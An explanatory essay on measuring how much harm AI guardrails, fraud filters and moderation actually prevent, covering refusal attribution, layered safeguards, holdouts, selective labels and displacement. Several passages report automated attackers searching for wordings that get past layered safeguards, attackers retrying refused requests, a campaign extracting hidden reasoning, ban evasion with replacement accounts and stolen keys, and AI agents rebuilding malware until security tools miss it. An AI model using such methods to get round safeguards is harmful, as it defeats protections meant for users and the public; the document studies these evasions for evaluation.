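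Tests of guarded chatbots usually report how many harmful requests the whole system refused. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) divided that total between the guardrail and the model. Their guardrails answer a blocked request with a fixed message and never pass it to the model. The researchers counted the guardrail's blocks by searching for that exact message, then had another language model judge which of the remaining answers were refusals. No request can be in both groups. Anyone with stored responses from an earlier test can make the same count.

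The main comparison used one guardrail, WildGuard, in front of two openly available models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each condition had 100 harmful requests, and the conditions varied in what the guardrail could read.

| What the guardrail could read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
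| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two conditions can occur in real use. An attacker who disguises a request does not also send the plain version, but a benchmark stores both, and test software can pass the plain version to the guardrail by mistake. Doing so reduced the rate of harmful answers from between 25% and 48% to 1%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a results table would normally describe all three conditions identically. They examined other researchers' test software and found designs that make this mistake easy, but they found no published result inflated by it.

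In another comparison, two versions of InternVL3 with different guardrails refused 100 and 91 out of 100 requests, so they looked about equally safe. The first guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals. The second could not read the part of the input that contained the requests, so all 91 refusals came from the model itself. A customer who saw only the totals might have thought the two guardrails were about equally effective.

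### The same requests without the guardrail

Zhang and colleagues stress that the guardrail's share divides up refusals, not prevented harm. The share assigns credit in order, starting with the guardrail, so the guardrail gets credit for blocking a request even if the model would have refused it. To find the guardrail's causal effect, researchers need a matched run, in which they send the same requests to the same model without the guardrail and count the harmful answers. Banks cannot test a thief's payment this way. The matched run shows what the model would have answered, but not what a user would have done with the answer.

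The guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but the matched runs show that it prevented only 8 harmful answers, because InternVL3 gave harmful answers to just 8 of the 100 requests without it. The same guardrail also produced nearly all the refusals in front of Pixtral, which refuses much less often on its own. There it prevented 58 harmful answers, cutting the number from 60 to 2.

The rules for the two filters also apply to the guardrail and InternVL3's own training, if the baseline is an imaginary model that answers every request harmfully. The guardrail alone would stop 99 harmful answers and the training alone would stop 92, for a standalone total of 191. The guardrail's last-added credit is 8 and its Shapley value is 53.5. The company that runs InternVL3 needs the last-added credit to decide whether the guardrail is worth having.

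How often the guardrail blocks harmless requests also matters. It blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests sent in the same way. If one request in 100 were harmful and live traffic resembled the test sets, the guardrail would block about 136 harmless requests for every harmful answer it prevented.

With disguised requests, each condition had 28 to 30 blocks and 9 to 20 fewer harmful answers than the matched runs, though the smallest of these reductions could be due to chance. The reductions equal between a third and two-thirds of the number of blocks. Most of the other blocks probably applied to requests that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly.

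### Whether layers fail on the same requests

Adding layers helps most when they make different mistakes. If the mistakes of filters A and B were unrelated, each would miss 20% of requests and both would miss 4%, so together they would stop 96 of 100 instead of 90. The general formula is:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of requests that each filter misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the filters miss exactly the same requests. For A and B, ρ is 0.375, because 0.04 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.10.

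Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure this overlap for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They took 100 harmful tasks from a public benchmark and ran an automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced and searched for wordings that would get past it. They distinguish three estimands, meaning quantities that a study sets out to estimate:

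- whether the same harmful tasks get past two safeguards when the attacker tailors its wording to each;
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula requires;
- how often an attacker gets past the whole stack of safeguards when they run together.

None of these can replace another. An attacker may get the same task past filter A with one prompt and past filter B with a different one, even though each filter would have caught the prompt that the other missed.

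For the first estimand, Alotaibi and Ahmed needed to know how much agreement to expect from the attack itself. Two runs against the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.620. The highest correlation between any two safeguards was 0.646. This difference is too small to be meaningful, because the estimates averaged to get 0.620 differed by up to 0.094. The safeguards tend to fail on the same tasks, mainly because some tasks are easy to get the model to do. The study found no evidence that any particular pair shares a weakness beyond that.

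For the second estimand, they ran the same 800 attack prompts past every safeguard. Two safeguards blocked none, two others blocked 7 and 30, and all four returned the model's own answer to the rest. A separate guard model blocked 786, so one of the system's seven layers provided nearly all the protection against this attacker. That result depended on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attempts in the main attack and 19% when another language model rewrote the requests, although the second attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts.

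When the experiment was repeated on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the number of prompts a safeguard blocked was a poor measure of the credit it deserved. A detector based on the model's internal activity blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the results were almost the same as with no safeguard, because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. A filter that flags unusual text blocked only 295 prompts but changed the results much more.

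### The assembled stack

The third estimand matters most to a company running all the layers at once. With the guard model included, attackers succeeded on only about 2% of tasks, too few to compare, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six layers without it. Attackers succeeded on 74% of tasks against the unprotected model and 65% against the strongest single layer. On 47% of tasks, they got past every one of the six layers when each was tested separately, so the six together were predicted to lower the success rate by 27 percentage points. They lowered it by 17, to 57%.

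Shapley values are hard to calculate for safeguards because they depend on how every combination performs. If a company cannot predict how a combination will perform from its parts, it has to test each one, and seven safeguards have 128 combinations, including the one with no safeguards. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) divided the burden of stroke among ten risk factors. Ten factors can be removed in about 3.6 million orders, so they averaged over a random sample of orders and used a statistical model to estimate how much disease would remain after each removal. A company could also sample orders, but it would still have to test each combination in the sample by attacking it.

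False refusals were even harder to predict from tests of individual safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts to Vicuna and counted a refusal whenever a filter blocked the prompt or the model declined to answer. The unprotected model refused 8. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the combined stack refused 83. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398. Some layers alter the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what the model and later layers receive.

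These results come from two small models from 2023 tested on single questions, not conversations, so the percentages may be very different for current commercial systems. The accounting method would fail in the same way wherever layers affect one another. The stack refused 83 harmless prompts, including 23 that every safeguard had let through when tested alone. A company that counted only the refusals each layer caused in separate tests would leave those 23 out of its net figure.

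## Finding out what blocked requests and payments would have led to

Researchers can rerun a test request with the safeguard switched off, but a company with real customers rarely has that option. When a payment processor declines a payment, no cardholder will dispute it, so the processor does not find out whether it was fraud. It learns only about the payments it allowed, which are the ones that looked safe.

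Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can record. In their example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and social media moderation.

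Outcomes in the cases that were allowed don't reliably show what the blocked ones would have led to. If 1% of the payments a filter allows are fraudulent, the share among those it blocks could still be 5% or 95%. Comparing blocked and allowed cases with the same recorded details may not help, because a human decision-maker, such as a judge, also reacts to things that nobody recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only partial answers when such unrecorded factors matter. To get a single estimate, it assumes that the records capture everything relevant to the decision and that every kind of case had some chance of being allowed. An automated filter can meet the first condition because engineers can log all its inputs. But if it blocks every payment with a score above 50, it fails the second, since no allowed payments have scores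 that high.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some judges being stricter than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and removes those a model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how often the remaining defendants failed to appear with how often those released by the stricter judge did. A company could do the same with human reviewers if it assigned cases to them at random. The method cannot show what would have happened in cases that even the most lenient reviewer blocks.

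### The applicants lenders turned away

Lenders met this problem decades earlier, and they call working out whether rejected applicants would have repaid "reject inference". In *Can reject inference ever work?*, Hand and Henley (1993) concluded that knowing the rejected applicants' characteristics does not help unless the lender makes further assumptions. According to *Solving sample selection bias in credit scoring*, the only robust approach Hand and Henley saw was to accept some applicants the lender would normally reject and observe whether they repay.

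In 1997, one lender gave credit to nearly all applicants for one product and recorded which of them its usual rule would have rejected, about a third. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) used the lender's data to build a model from only the applicants the rule would have accepted. The model correctly classified 76% of such applicants, but only 71% of all applicants. A common correction, which gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, hardly changed the 71% figure.

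The gap can be much larger when a lender is choosier. In a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a test on accepted applicants suggested that 1.4% of a model's loans would go bad, when the true share was 21%. *Fighting Sampling Bias* also compared ten ways of training a model, using real loans that the online lender Monedo had approved at random. The worst was to assume that every rejected applicant would have defaulted. Of the loans that the resulting model would have approved, 31% went bad, compared with 24% for a model that ignored rejected applicants. A company makes the same assumption about blocked payments when it counts every one as a prevented fraud.

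### Releasing a random share

Payment companies can use a holdout, a small random share of cases left without the safeguard, to observe the outcomes. Michael Manapat, who worked on fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, explained the method in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his example, a company trains a fraud model, blocks payments with it for a year, and then trains a new model in the same way on the newer data. The new model performs much worse. Manapat attributed most of the decline to the old model blocking the payments most likely to be fraudulent, which kept their outcomes out of the newer data, though thieves may also have changed their habits.

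The remedy is to let through a few of the payments that the model would have blocked. If a payment had a probability p of being released, it stands for 1/p payments like it:

estimated frauds among flagged payments = sum of (y ÷ p) over the released ones

Here y is 1 if the payment turned out to be fraudulent and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this estimation method inverse-probability weighting. To estimate the loss instead of the number of frauds, the analyst multiplies each y by the amount of the payment.

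Suppose a processor flags 100,000 payments in a month, releases 1% of them at random and blocks the rest. Of the 1,000 released payments, 300 turn out to be fraudulent, at an average of $80 each. Each released payment represents 100 flagged ones, so about 30,000 of the flagged payments were fraudulent, and blocking 99% of them prevented about $2.4 million in losses. If the processor had treated every flagged payment as an $80 fraud, it would have reported $8 million.

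The sample is large enough to give a fairly precise share. The 95% interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000)

or roughly 27% to 33%, which puts the loss between $2.2 million and $2.6 million if the average of $80 is exact. Amounts usually vary a lot, though. If the fraudulent payments had a standard deviation of $160, the interval for the loss would widen to between $1.8 million and $3.0 million. The holdout itself would cost $24,000 in fraud that the processor could have stopped.

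This estimate replaces several of the guesses needed to get from blocked events to prevented losses. A released payment counts as fraud only if a thief made it, the bank approved it, and the cardholder later disputed it. The 30% therefore excludes payments the bank would have declined anyway, so it is a last-added credit for the processor's filter. It does not show whether blocked thieves used the stolen cards at another shop, and it misses fraud that cardholders never noticed. Disputes can take weeks to arrive, so Manapat allowed about 60 days before treating the outcomes as known.

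Releasing the same share of payments at every score wastes money, because the company learns little from a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommended releasing more payments near the threshold and very few at the highest scores. In an invented example, a legitimate released payment has a weight of four and a fraudulent one has a weight of five. The estimated share of fraud among flagged payments is then 5/9, or 56%, rather than the 50% an unweighted count would give.

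Very small release probabilities make the estimates unstable. If a company releases one in 10,000 of its highest-scoring payments, each one that gets through counts as 10,000 in the estimate. In a chart Manapat showed, weighted estimates over a rolling 90-day period jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period. Retries cause a different problem, because a thief may try the same card ten times in a row, and those attempts are not independent evidence. Manapat dealt with this by releasing or blocking the whole checkout session.

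### Customers blocked by mistake

The holdout also shows how many legitimate payments the filter flags. In the hypothetical month, 700 of the 1,000 released payments were legitimate, so the processor flagged about 70,000 legitimate payments. It could not get this number from complaints, because many customers just pay another way or give up. If each wrongly blocked payment cost the shop and the customer more than about $34 in total, the harm from these blocks would exceed the $2.4 million of prevented fraud.

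The filter's errors can look serious or minor, depending on the denominator. The 70,000 wrongly blocked payments are 70% of the payments that the filter flagged, but only 0.7% of all legitimate payments if customers made ten million of those that month. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 0.7% for a filter that is usually wrong when it blocks a payment.

The holdout contains payments with a range of scores, so the processor can also work out what a different threshold would have done. If nearly all payments scoring between 50 and 60 turn out to be legitimate, for example, it might start allowing them. Without the holdout, it wouldn't know how those payments would have turned out and could only guess how much fraud the change would let in.

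### Just above and just below the threshold

A platform that blocks everything above a certain score can estimate the effect of blocking cases near that score without letting through any it would normally block. Suppose it deletes comments that a classifier scores at 0.90 or more. A comment scoring 0.901 is hardly different from one scoring 0.899, but the platform deletes only the first. A regression-discontinuity design compares what happens after comments just above the threshold with what happens after comments just below it, almost as if the platform had chosen at random which ones to delete.

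Real thresholds are seldom strict. Moderators may delete a lower-scoring comment after a user reports it, and another system may exempt a higher-scoring one. The "fuzzy" version of the design allows for this:

effect of a deletion = jump in the later outcome at the threshold ÷ jump in the share deleted at the threshold

If the share of comments deleted rises from 30% to 80% at the threshold, and users just above it later break the rules 0.05 fewer times on average than users just below it, then each extra deletion prevented an average of 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 violations.

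This design requires an outcome that can be observed on both sides of the threshold. A declined payment produces no such outcome, so the design cannot show directly whether the payment was fraudulent. It is better suited to measuring what people do after a platform blocks them.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the design to 412 million Facebook comments that 1.3 million American adults posted in the summer of 2022. Cheng worked at Meta. The study examined a classifier for violence and incitement that had two thresholds. Facebook hid comments that scored above the lower threshold. It deleted those that scored above the higher one and warned the people who posted them. The table gives the main effects of deletion, with averages for cases just below the deletion threshold. The rows on threads cover only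 threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time.

| Later outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the thread that Facebook hid or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| All comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| First-time offender's comments that Facebook hid or deleted within 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
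| First-time offender's comments and posts within 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |

Deleting a comment roughly halved first-time offenders' violations in the following week. Over 28 days, they still had fewer comments hidden or deleted, but the researchers could no longer detect a drop in how much they posted. Other people in short threads also broke the rules less after a deletion, but there was no detectable effect in longer threads. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect in any of these cases.

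These results count only violations that Facebook caught, so a user who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped making them. The comparison may also understate the effect of deletion, because Facebook was already hiding many of the comments just below the deletion threshold. The study therefore compared deleting a comment with hiding it, rather than with leaving it alone.

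The results apply only to comments that scored near the threshold, because Facebook did not leave up a comparable set of comments that scored far above it. Deleting an obvious threat might prevent more violations than deleting a borderline insult, or it might prevent fewer if people who post obvious threats are harder to deter. Multiplying 0.12 by all of Facebook's deletions to estimate the total number of prevented violations would assume that the average effect is the same far above the threshold as near it.

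### Warnings that spoil their own data

When a bank blocks a payment, its data don't show whether the payment would have led to a loss. Successful warnings are a worse problem for measurement because each one looks like a false alarm. If a customer cancels a transfer after a warning, the bank records no loss, just as it would if the transfer had been harmless.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in 2019 that this makes medical prediction models "victims of their own success". *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerous falls in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

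Suppose the model issues 100 warnings. Without treatment, 80 of those patients would have deteriorated, but treatment prevents this in 60 of them. The hospital's records show 100 warnings and 20 patients who deteriorated. An evaluator who compares warnings with outcomes would count 80 false alarms, when there were only 20. The company that sells the model could count the same 80 cases as prevented emergencies, when only 60 were. The outcomes alone don't show which count is closer to the truth.

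The error grows when engineers retrain the model on these records. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with the records of 130,000 patients, changing the recorded outcome wherever a warning would have averted it. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and 5% of its correct warnings prevented the death. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors it left unflagged fell from 44% to 27% after one round of retraining. The average over all rounds fell from 60% to 48%. Marking the treated patients in the data, or leaving them out, mostly did not restore this share. In the later version of the study, the relative loss after one retraining ranged from 9% to 39%, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*.

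Predictions can also make themselves come true, which makes a harmful system look accurate. This is the reverse of the sepsis example, where the system's benefit looks like error. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a model gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival, so doctors do not offer a machine that would oxygenate the patient's blood, and the patient dies. A new version of the model, trained on such deaths, puts the chance for similar patients at zero.

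Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) replied to Lenert and colleagues in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that a prognostic model should estimate a patient's risk if nobody intervenes. Measuring prevented harm requires the same estimate. Making it requires a record of who received treatment and enough information about why, but Balcarcel and colleagues caution that hospital data may not contain all the reasons. They suggest randomly choosing which wards or hospitals use the model, though such trials are slow and expensive.

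Blocking and behavioural change can also occur together. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers whose published model changes how people behave and who see outcomes only for the people they accept. In one of its examples, the accepted cases all have the same features and the same outcome under a range of models, so the decision-maker could not learn anything about the people it turns away by retraining on those cases.

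### Requests too dangerous to release

A payment processor can let a few hundred frauds through, but an AI company cannot randomly answer requests for help with a poisoning. Making the holdout smaller does not solve the problem. If a share q of released cases lead to harm, getting a 95% margin of error down to a tenth of the estimate takes about 384 × (1 − q) ÷ q releases. About 384 × (1 − q) of those releases are expected to lead to harm, which is close to 384 whenever harm is rare.

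For the flagged payments, with q at 30%, that means releasing about 900 payments and allowing about 270 frauds, costing some $21,500. If one refused request in 10,000 would lead to a violent crime, the company would have to answer 3.8 million requests it would otherwise refuse, and expect 384 crimes. A rougher estimate would require answering fewer requests, but any useful estimate would still mean allowing some crimes. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise a similar objection to randomly switching off moderation, and add that malicious users could exploit the experiment.

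In shadow mode, a company runs a new filter without letting it block anything, records what it would have blocked, and follows what happens in those cases. This avoids deliberately releasing anything that the company currently blocks. The lender that approved nearly everyone in 1997 did much the same with its usual rule. For a chatbot, shadow mode can show how much a proposed filter would add to the existing safeguards, but not what those safeguards already prevent. It also becomes hard to defend once the new filter flags plainly dangerous requests.

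Expert review does not require releasing any blocked requests or payments. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' judgements to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. In simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the method performed best in every case except the one designed to make it fail. If the experts share a mistake, the filled-in outcomes will repeat it. Reviewers of refused requests would also have to judge whether the person would have used the answer. This is harder than judging whether the request looks malicious or the answer would be dangerous, and reviewers seldom have evidence about it.

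Following people after a refusal can provide some of that evidence. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates how risky rejected mortgage applicants were by checking whether they fell behind on other debts within two years. This works because credit bureaus track nearly all of them. No comparable record exists for people a chatbot refused, although some return to the same service, like the user who planned the campaign against the Japanese prime minister. An AI company whose filter scores requests could use the method of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues and compare what users did after a request scored just above or just below the threshold for refusal. The company wouldn't have to answer anything it now refuses, but it would lose track of users who switched to another chatbot.

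It is unclear whether any AI lab has published a holdout on refusals. Anthropic's ban totals and OpenAI's case studies do not come from random samples of requests that would normally be refused but were let through. A lab could ethically run a holdout on refused requests where the worst plausible outcome is minor, such as questions about picking a lock. The follow-up conversations might show how many of the people asking had an innocent purpose, but the lab would not see whether anyone used the answer to break into a house.

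## Blocked users who try again or go elsewhere

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can give up, try again, turn to another tool or choose another victim. The safeguard prevents the whole harm only if the user gives up. Displacement is harm that moves to another tool, target, time or method.

Suppose a chatbot's safeguards block 100 fraudsters, each of whom would otherwise have taken $1,000 from customers of the same bank.

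| Response | Fraudsters | What they do next | Loss that still occurs | Net loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 40 | Nothing | $0 | $40,000 |
| Retry | 30 | 20 get through and take $1,000 each | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Switch tool | 20 | 10 succeed with a weaker model and take $1,000 each | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Switch target | 10 | All rob another bank's customers, taking $600 each | $6,000 | $4,000 |
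| Total | 100 | | $36,000 | $64,000 |

A company that took credit for every blocked fraudster would report preventing $100,000 in losses, although total losses fell by only $64,000. The first bank could truthfully say that its own customers lost $70,000 less, because the $6,000 difference was taken from customers elsewhere. Blocking fraudsters can even do harm if they switch targets. If the ten fraudsters had found more trusting victims and taken $1,500 from each, blocking them would have added $5,000 to total losses.

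### The arithmetic of retries

A filter that stops 99% of attempts stops 99% of attackers only if each of them tries once. If an attacker makes up to n attempts and quits after the first success, and each attempt has the same chance s of getting through, then:

share of attackers who get through = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

average blocks per attacker = (1 − s) ÷ s × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

Suppose 1,000 attackers each try up to 100 times, stopping once they succeed, and each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through. About 634 of them eventually succeed. The filter logs about 62,800 blocks but stops only about 366 people. About 26,200 of those blocks (42%) come from attackers who later succeed.

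| Attempts the filter stops | Attempts each attacker can make | Attackers stopped, of 1,000 | Blocks logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 904 | 9,500 |
| 99% | 100 | 366 | 62,800 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 905 | 95,100 |

The number of blocks depends on how persistent attackers are as well as how well the filter protects. The first and last rows describe almost identical protection, yet a company in the last row could report ten times as many blocks. A company that moved from the second row to the first, by cutting off each attacker after ten attempts, would stop two and a half times as many people but report 85% fewer blocks.

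The formula holds only if attempts are independent, which they seldom are. If 1% of the 1,000 attackers know a wording that always works and the rest never find one, the filter still stops 99% of first attempts, but only ten people get through, no matter how many times the others try. A benchmark that sends each request once gives the same result in this case as in the one where 634 get through.

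Attackers who learn from refusals do better than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but thousands of blocks helped the lab learn which techniques worked, and it then built a larger campaign on those. Attackers can also automate the retries. In a Russian spying operation that Anthropic described, AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

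Sometimes a refused user tries again with a lesser request. A user running pro-Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the user settled for claims from anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected the people who would have been named, but the propaganda continued. The harm prevented is the difference between the harm the first story would have done and the harm done by the story that replaced it.

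### Bans and replacement accounts

Banning an account limits the number of attempts only if a new account is hard to get. An attacker who gets ten attempts from each of ten accounts still has 100 attempts. In February 2026, Anthropic described resellers of Claude access that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Even a mass ban may prevent little misuse. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. The ban added thousands to Anthropic's count of banned accounts, but how much copying it prevented depends on how much traffic the operators lost in the move.

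Other attackers use accounts that belong to somebody else. A French-speaking hacker used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, for a month to attack European political parties. The hacker's tool rotated the keys and mixed its traffic with the owners' traffic. Closing such an account cuts off a legitimate customer and takes one key away from the thief.

Blocked users who keep trying do not always get through. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. But the same criminal had stolen working keys from an AI vendor and used them to attack unrelated targets.

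These cases don't show what share of banned users return, because Anthropic chose them for being notable rather than typical. A company can recognise a returning user only if something links the new account to the old one, such as a payment card or a habit of phrasing. Careful users leave the fewest links, so a measured return rate is a minimum.

### Harm beyond what other tools allow

How much harm a refusal prevents also depends on what else the user could turn to. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the argument from marginal risk, under which harm counts against a model only if it goes beyond what web search, closed models or other existing tools already allow. They were writing about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download.

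Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, establishes how much of the harm already occurs, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of extra harm, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

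They reached opposite conclusions on two of their examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools to do this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for nonconsensual sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000, but open models could be adapted to depict a particular person, and someone with no skill could use them. The marginal risk of an old harm can therefore still be high if a new tool makes the harm much easier to cause.

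The same subtraction gives the value of a refusal:

harm prevented = chance of harm if the model answers − chance of harm with the best alternative

Suppose an attacker would succeed 20% of the time with the leading model, 15% with an open-weight model and 5% with a search engine. A refusal by the leading model lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points if the search engine is the only alternative, but by 5 points if the attacker can run the open-weight model.

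The best open-weight models now trail the leading closed ones by months, so this difference does not last. If a newly released capability would lead to 20 successful attacks a month and an open model matches it after six months, refusals can prevent at most 120 attacks by people willing to switch. The delay may prevent more if defenders use it to repair the flaws those attacks exploit. But as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it.

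Marginal risk is a form of last-added credit, so if five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, each can say its model adds no risk. The baseline also rises with every release. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small, even though total risk has risen by 63%.

### Open models and resold access

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson also quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who said that the safeguards of older models, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek,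 are easy to overcome. At worst, he said, an attacker can start a new session and try again.

The two routes the agency named avoid different safeguards. An attacker who downloads an open model avoids the closed model's filters, refusals and bans. An attacker who buys resold access to a closed model can still be refused, but a ban applies to the reseller's account or to the owner of a stolen key. Refusals may therefore still prevent harm by buyers of resold access when bans no longer do.

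The agency's finding shows that the alternatives are good enough to use. It can't be used to calculate a rate of displacement, because it doesn't include how many of the attackers had first been refused elsewhere. Some may have started with an open model because it was cheap.

Estimates of marginal risk also depend on what the analyst counts as marginal. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get, but that the agents work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. An analyst would find almost no marginal risk by considering only what attackers can do, but might find a lot by considering how many organisations they can attack in a week. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for automated searches is a poor guide to late 2026 because it dates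 from early 2024, when they knew of no successful malicious use of open models for that purpose.

Switching is difficult or risky for some users. Tse and colleagues note that running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which favours well-resourced attackers. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open models. Resellers can also cheat their customers. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' credentials.

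A banned user may also have no need to switch to another AI system because they have already built what they wanted. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it.

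Failed bans can also improve the alternatives available to blocked users. Anthropic argues that models trained on Claude's answers gain some of its abilities but not its safeguards, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because the labs that train them are its competitors. If Anthropic is right and a lab that evaded its bans publishes such a model, Claude's later refusals to other users will prevent less harm, because those users can turn to the published model instead.

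### Crime that moves and communities that leave

Criminologists have measured displacement for decades, usually by comparing a protected place with the area around it. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed the benefit spreading beyond the protected place or target, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the movement of crime between places with the original reduction. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was generally smaller than the original reduction.

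A 2011 review by Bowers and colleagues found 44 studies of policing focused on particular places. A combined estimate from the 16 with enough data leaned towards benefits spreading to surrounding areas, although the effect there was not statistically significant.

Bowers and Shane Johnson had earlier proposed a measure that an AI company could adapt:

displacement quotient = change in the surrounding area ÷ change in the protected area

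The displacement quotient divides the change in harm in the surrounding area by the change in the targeted area, with both measured relative to a control area to remove the general trend. If a new filter cuts scams on one chatbot by 400 a month and scams on other services rise by 100, the quotient is −0.25. The rise elsewhere offsets a quarter of the reduction, leaving a net reduction of 300 a month. A positive quotient means that scams fell on the other services too, and one below −1 means that scams rose elsewhere by more than they fell on the chatbot. For AI, the change in the surrounding area is hard to measure because nobody keeps central logs of what people do with downloaded models. The analyst would have to count scams from victims' reports and work out which tool the scammers used.

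Steering locks on cars are a closer parallel to AI safeguards than street policing is. West Germany required them on old and new cars in the 1960s, and thefts fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars in the early 1970s, and thieves turned to older ones. Safeguards on new AI models resemble the British rule because older open models remain available.

After Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that many members stopped using the site and those who stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%. The study did not cover what those who left did elsewhere. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later tracked two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. Both became less active and gained fewer newcomers, but members of one, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, showed more signs of radicalisation.

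These findings probably make chatbot bans look more effective than they are. A propagandist who leaves a large platform loses an audience, and a burglar who leaves a familiar street has to learn another one, but a chatbot user needs no audience and can get an equally useful answer from another company's model. Some attackers have automated the change. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model had software that switched to a victim's keys as soon as it obtained them.

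Amateurs may still give up, but an average over all users can hide how often professionals switch. Suppose 900 amateurs would each cause $100 of harm and 100 professionals would each cause $10,000. If 10% of the amateurs and 90% of the professionals switch successfully, the 18% of users who switch account for 83% of the harm.

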